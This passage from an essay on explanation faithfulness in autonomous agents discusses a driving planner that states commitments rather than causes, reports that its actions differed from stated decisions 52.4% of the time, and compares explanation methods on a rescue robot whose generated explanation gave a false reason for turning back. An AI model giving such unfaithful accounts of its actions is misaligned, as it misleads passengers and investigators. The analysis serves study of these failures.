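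This changes what makes the words correct. "I am slowing down because of the cyclist" is a claim about cause, and it is false if the cyclist made no difference. "I will slow to 20 km/h" is a commitment, and anyone with the planned path can check whether it is kept. It doesn't describe how the model reached its decision, so it can't be wrong about that. Peters argued that people's stated reasons are informative partly because people go on to act in line with them, and this planner has been trained to do something similar for the next three seconds.

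The commitment covers the decision but not the reason given for it. If the model stops at a crossing with both a pedestrian and a parked van, its commitment to stop doesn't show which one mattered. Traffic rules are a partial exception. When the model detects a red light within reach, the system rules out keeping speed or accelerating, so the red light limits the choice. Zhang and colleagues also let simple rules issue the decision directly, such as stopping or slowing down at a red light. In those cases, "because the light is red" is as faithful as MYCIN's explanations were. The driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

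A planner that follows a written decision will also follow a mistaken one, which a planner that relied on its cameras might have ignored. The system limits this danger by excluding decisions that look unsafe, but it can do so only if it has detected the hazard.

The commitment also concerns the car's plan, which the car revises constantly. The car's actions over the following seconds differed from the stated decision 52.4% of the time. Some of these differences are reasonable, since a car should change its plan when a child runs into the road. But a passenger who hears "slowing down" cares about what the car does, and an investigator reading the statements after a crash could easily mistake them for a record of how the car moved.

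### What each method can certify

The rescue robot turned back at a doorway because dust on a sensor registered as a wall. A generator trained on rescuers' commentary wrote that the floor beyond looked unsafe. The last column shows how each alternative would probably have done in this case.

| Method | What a good result certifies | The dusty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from explanations (Terra and colleagues) | The explanation matches a known share of the agent's recorded actions | Could show that the robot usually turns back when it detects a wall |
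| Testing claims (FAX) | Changing this part of the state changes the action here | Refutes the claim about the floor, and could trace the decision to the sensor reading |
| Writing from the log (Vineis and colleagues) | The events described are in the log | Reports that a "wall" reading came before the turn |
| Rewarding mentions (Cheah and colleagues) | For the kinds of influence tested, mentions go with measured effects | Helps only if training included similar influences |
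| Describing activations | Descriptions were right where experimenters knew the answer | May reveal that the network represents a wall, but not that this made it turn |
| Commitments (Commit2Drive) | The plan matches the stated decision | Confirms that the robot planned to turn back |

None of them would reveal the dust by itself, because the robot's program has no information that the wall isn't real. But an operator who learns that the robot turned back because of a wall can look at the doorway, see no wall there, and clean the sensor.
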